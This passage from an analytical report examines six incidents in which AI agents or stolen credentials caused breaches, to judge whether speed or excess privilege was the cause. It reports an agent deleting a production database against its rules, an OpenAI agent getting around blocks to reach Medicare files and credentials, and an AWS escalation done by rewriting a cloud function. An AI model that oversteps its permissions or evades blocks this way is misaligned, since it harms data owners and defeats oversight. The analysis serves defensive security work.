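Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then only recovering the data could help. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether that was possible. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions when anyone revoked the token.

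Crane's post quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the safety rules it broke. A model's after-the-fact explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it made the call, but the quoted rules do show that the agent had been told not to run destructive commands unasked. Railway's server didn't have those instructions and checked only the token.

### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift read customers' records in Salesforce, a system for managing sales and support. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. Google's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), found that the thieves used the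 tokens against Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

As far as anyone has reported, no AI agent chose these calls. The thieves used tokens that an AI product had held. According to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), they copied large volumes of support cases, accounts and sales records, looking for further credentials such as Amazon access keys. A slower thief would have got much the same data, since a program making only six calls a minute around the clock could have made 86,400 calls in those ten days.

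Detection was slow, partly because the thieves deleted their query jobs. On 20 August, Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the announcement did not indicate that thieves already had them. Until Google issued a public warning on 26 August, a customer who took Salesloft's notice for routine maintenance had little reason to check its records for data theft.

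The thieves lost access when the companies involved revoked the tokens. Wiz reports that Google revoked the tokens for a small number of mailboxes connected to Drift, which the thieves had opened on 9 August. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's other tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's marketplace.

Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference, because the thieves also had refresh tokens and could probably have obtained new ones. If Salesloft had tied the refresh tokens to a secret key kept in separate hardware, the thieves could not have used the copied tokens without that key. Narrower permissions for Drift would have reduced what they could copy, and an alarm on bulk exports might have ended the ten-day theft sooner.

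### A portal that didn't need a password

In June 2026 an AI agent got into a government system without a credential. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

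The agent found that the portal's public reporting interface would carry out instructions sent to it, and used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files and create a small test file. The weakness was therefore in the portal's software, and stricter logins or shorter-lived tokens would not have closed it. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote the prime minister as saying that blocks had told the agent "no" and that it found a way around them.

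The intrusion went unnoticed for much longer than it lasted. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

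If the intrusion took an hour, an agent 50 times slower would have needed about two days and would still have finished more than 11 weeks before the agency read the email.

In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports a later OpenAI statement that credentials were among the material the agent retrieved from the Medicare service. The same statement describes agents using an exposed access key at the health department of the state of Victoria. As at PocketOS, the agents needed only a key they could reach. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises and says the incidents happened during the company's internal training and evaluation.

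### Keys that strangers try within seconds

Speed matters most when a key leaks to the public internet. In *Compromised in 90 seconds*, CyberDesserts (2026) measured how long thieves take to use one. For five days in May, the researchers ran a server that looked like AI infrastructure and planted decoy keys for Amazon's AWS cloud in files where developers often keep credentials. They measured the delay from when the server logged somebody reading a key to when a separate company's alert system recorded somebody using it with AWS.

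In six cases, the delay before a stolen key was used was between 30 and 105 seconds, and in four of them it was under 90. The study separately gives a delay of 28 to 48 seconds for the first case, in which a program found the keys by trying 1,139 file addresses in 19 seconds and a second machine then used them. In another case, a program used a key after 74 seconds and spent the next six minutes trying it on Amazon's identity, storage, email and notification services. In a seventh case the delay was 37 minutes, probably because the thief's software handled stolen keys in batches.

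CyberDesserts describes the six as independent, but three of the keys went to the same group of machines in Microsoft's cloud, and the researchers think one operator probably ran those machines. The six are therefore probably about four separate operations. The study covers a single server in one region, and the researchers warn that the range is not a prediction for other companies.

Thieves also kept trying the keys for at least 17 hours after the researchers shut the server down. The researchers had left the keys valid, so this doesn't mean that Amazon is slow to withdraw a key.

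These were automated scripts, and the study contains no evidence that an AI agent ran them. Thieves were already fast in 2023, when researchers at the security company Palo Alto left AWS keys in public GitHub repositories. IT Brew (2023) reports that attackers picked up the keys in under five minutes. GitHub detected the leak within two minutes, and AWS also reacted automatically. The two experiments leaked keys in different places, so we can't use them to measure how much faster thieves have become.

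A person has almost no chance of responding in time. According to CyberDesserts, AWS typically delivers its activity logs 5 to 15 minutes after an API call. Even Honea's 60-second target for disabling a leaked key would be too slow in the two fastest cases.

One experiment suggests that limiting a key's permissions can contain a theft even when the thief acts within seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy AWS keys that thieves took between 29 August and 3 September. Ten seconds after one theft, the thief's program made 19 calls to an AI model that Amazon hosts. AWS refused them all because the account behind the key had no permission to do anything. Another operator made 34 calls in one second and learned little more than that the key was genuine.

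A real key has to permit something, so no operator can copy this arrangement exactly. If a key can read one storage folder, a thief may copy everything in it within seconds. But the operator decides in advance how much the folder holds, which limits what the thief can take with that key, however fast they act.

### Administrator access in eight minutes

The strongest example of a fast attack is an intrusion into an AWS account on 28 November 2025, which the security company Sysdig investigated. The attacker found valid test keys in publicly readable storage that also held data for AI models, and had administrator access eight minutes later.

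eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* explains the steps. The attacker first tried to take on administrator roles and failed. However, the stolen keys permitted changes to the code of small programs that run in Amazon's cloud, and one of these programs had much broader permissions than the keys. The attacker rewrote that program and, after several attempts, got it to create new access keys for an administrator and return them. The rewritten program was a confused deputy.

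Sysdig believes an AI system did much of the work. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* cites as one sign the attacker's attempts to use accounts that didn't exist, some with numbers made of ascending or descending digits. A person would probably have needed longer for the failed attempts. At one-fiftieth of the speed, the eight minutes would have been almost seven hours, enough time for someone to read an alarm and revoke the keys. In eight minutes, the account's owner might not even have received the logs.

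The escalation still depended on privilege, because the attacker could not have used this route at any speed if the test keys had not permitted code changes. Amazon blamed misconfigured storage and said its services had worked as designed.

Once the attacker had administrator access, revoking the stolen keys would not have been enough to shut them out. The attacker had new keys, had used 19 different identities in the account, and had started a publicly reachable server that allowed entry without AWS credentials. The owner would have had to find and remove all of these.

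### Comparing the causes

The first table collects the facts of the six cases.

| Case | Credential | Calls and time | How somebody noticed | When access ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's own access to the live database | Number unknown; seconds, according to Okta | The user found the data gone | Unknown |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen access and refresh tokens | Number unknown; at least ten days | Salesloft detected a problem by 20 August | When Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens |
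| AWS account, November 2025 | Keys in public storage | Number unknown; eight minutes to administrator access | Unknown | Unknown |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide token in a file | One deletion; nine seconds | The founder raised the alarm within ten minutes | Unknown |
| Decoy keys, May 2026 | Planted AWS keys | First use after about 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in another | Automatic alert | Keys still valid when the study appeared |
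| Medicare portal, June 2026 | None | Number unknown; about an hour at most | OpenAI's review of its own records | 15 September, when the portal went offline |

The second applies the test of a person's pace.

| Case | Main cause | Would a slower pace have prevented the harm? | Control most likely to have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Too much privilege | No | No write access to live data during the freeze |
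| Salesloft Drift | Stolen tokens, then slow detection | No | Refresh tokens tied to a key, narrower access |
| AWS account | Leaked keys with too much privilege | Possibly | No permission to change program code |
| PocketOS | Too much privilege | No | A token limited to domains, or delayed deletion |
| Decoy keys | Leaked keys | Possibly, had the keys been real | Few permissions, fixed before the leak |
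| Medicare portal | A software flaw, then slow detection | No | Repairing the flaw |

Speed was not the main cause of any of the six cases, but in the AWS intrusion and the decoy studies it left no time for a person to step in. This supports part of the speed argument, since controls that depend on a person reacting fail when an attack takes minutes. Agents holding permissions they didn't need better explains the Replit and PocketOS cases, which people often cite for the same argument.

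Slow withdrawal of access wasn't the main cause of any of these incidents either. The harm at Replit and PocketOS was complete before anyone could have revoked access, and the Salesforce thefts had gone on for days before the first public notice. The longest known gap between a warning and the end of access was in the Medicare case, where the portal closed more than five and a half days after OpenAI's email. That case involved no credential to revoke, but an evening job left running for that long would make about 2.4 million calls.

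Speed alone may already have let an AI break through a login. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions that Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login credentials, and more guesses mean a higher chance of success. The article doesn't give the number of guesses or the time they took, so readers can't tell from it whether those systems limited login attempts.

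### How far the incidents can be trusted

These six cases are not a representative sample. A deleted database makes a good story, especially if the agent apologises, but when a sub-agent reads 18,000 files after its access has been withdrawn, the victim may never find out. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, most of them not widely known. In October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for others, which most companies that an agent breaks into could not do.

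The cases also provide little evidence about the problems that come with many sub-agents. None is known to involve processes competing for a refresh token, or sub-agents that kept working after their orchestrator stopped. The evidence for those failures comes from software tests, bug reports and calculations. They may be absent from these cases because they do less harm, or because operators see them as ordinary faults and don't publicise them.

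Many of the accounts come from people with a stake in how the incidents are explained. Okta blames the speed of agents and sells identity products meant to handle it. Sysdig and Wiz sell security software. Abdelwahab works for the company whose interface deleted PocketOS's data, and Crane had contacted lawyers when he wrote his post. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents the Replit story as Lemkin's claim, and according to Tom's Hardware, the exact count of lost records comes from the agent's answers. The basic facts of the PocketOS case are the best supported, because both sides describe the same request and the same token.

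A good survey could show how common overly broad credentials are at companies that have had no incident. Okta cites a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and IBM, which sells identity software, as Okta does. According to Okta, the study sampled 600 organisations that had experienced AI incidents and found that 97% of them lacked proper access controls. Even if that description is right, the figure can't show that missing controls caused the incidents, because the sample has no incident-free organisations for comparison. It also doesn't measure whether an agent held a broader credential than its task required, which was the deciding fact at PocketOS.
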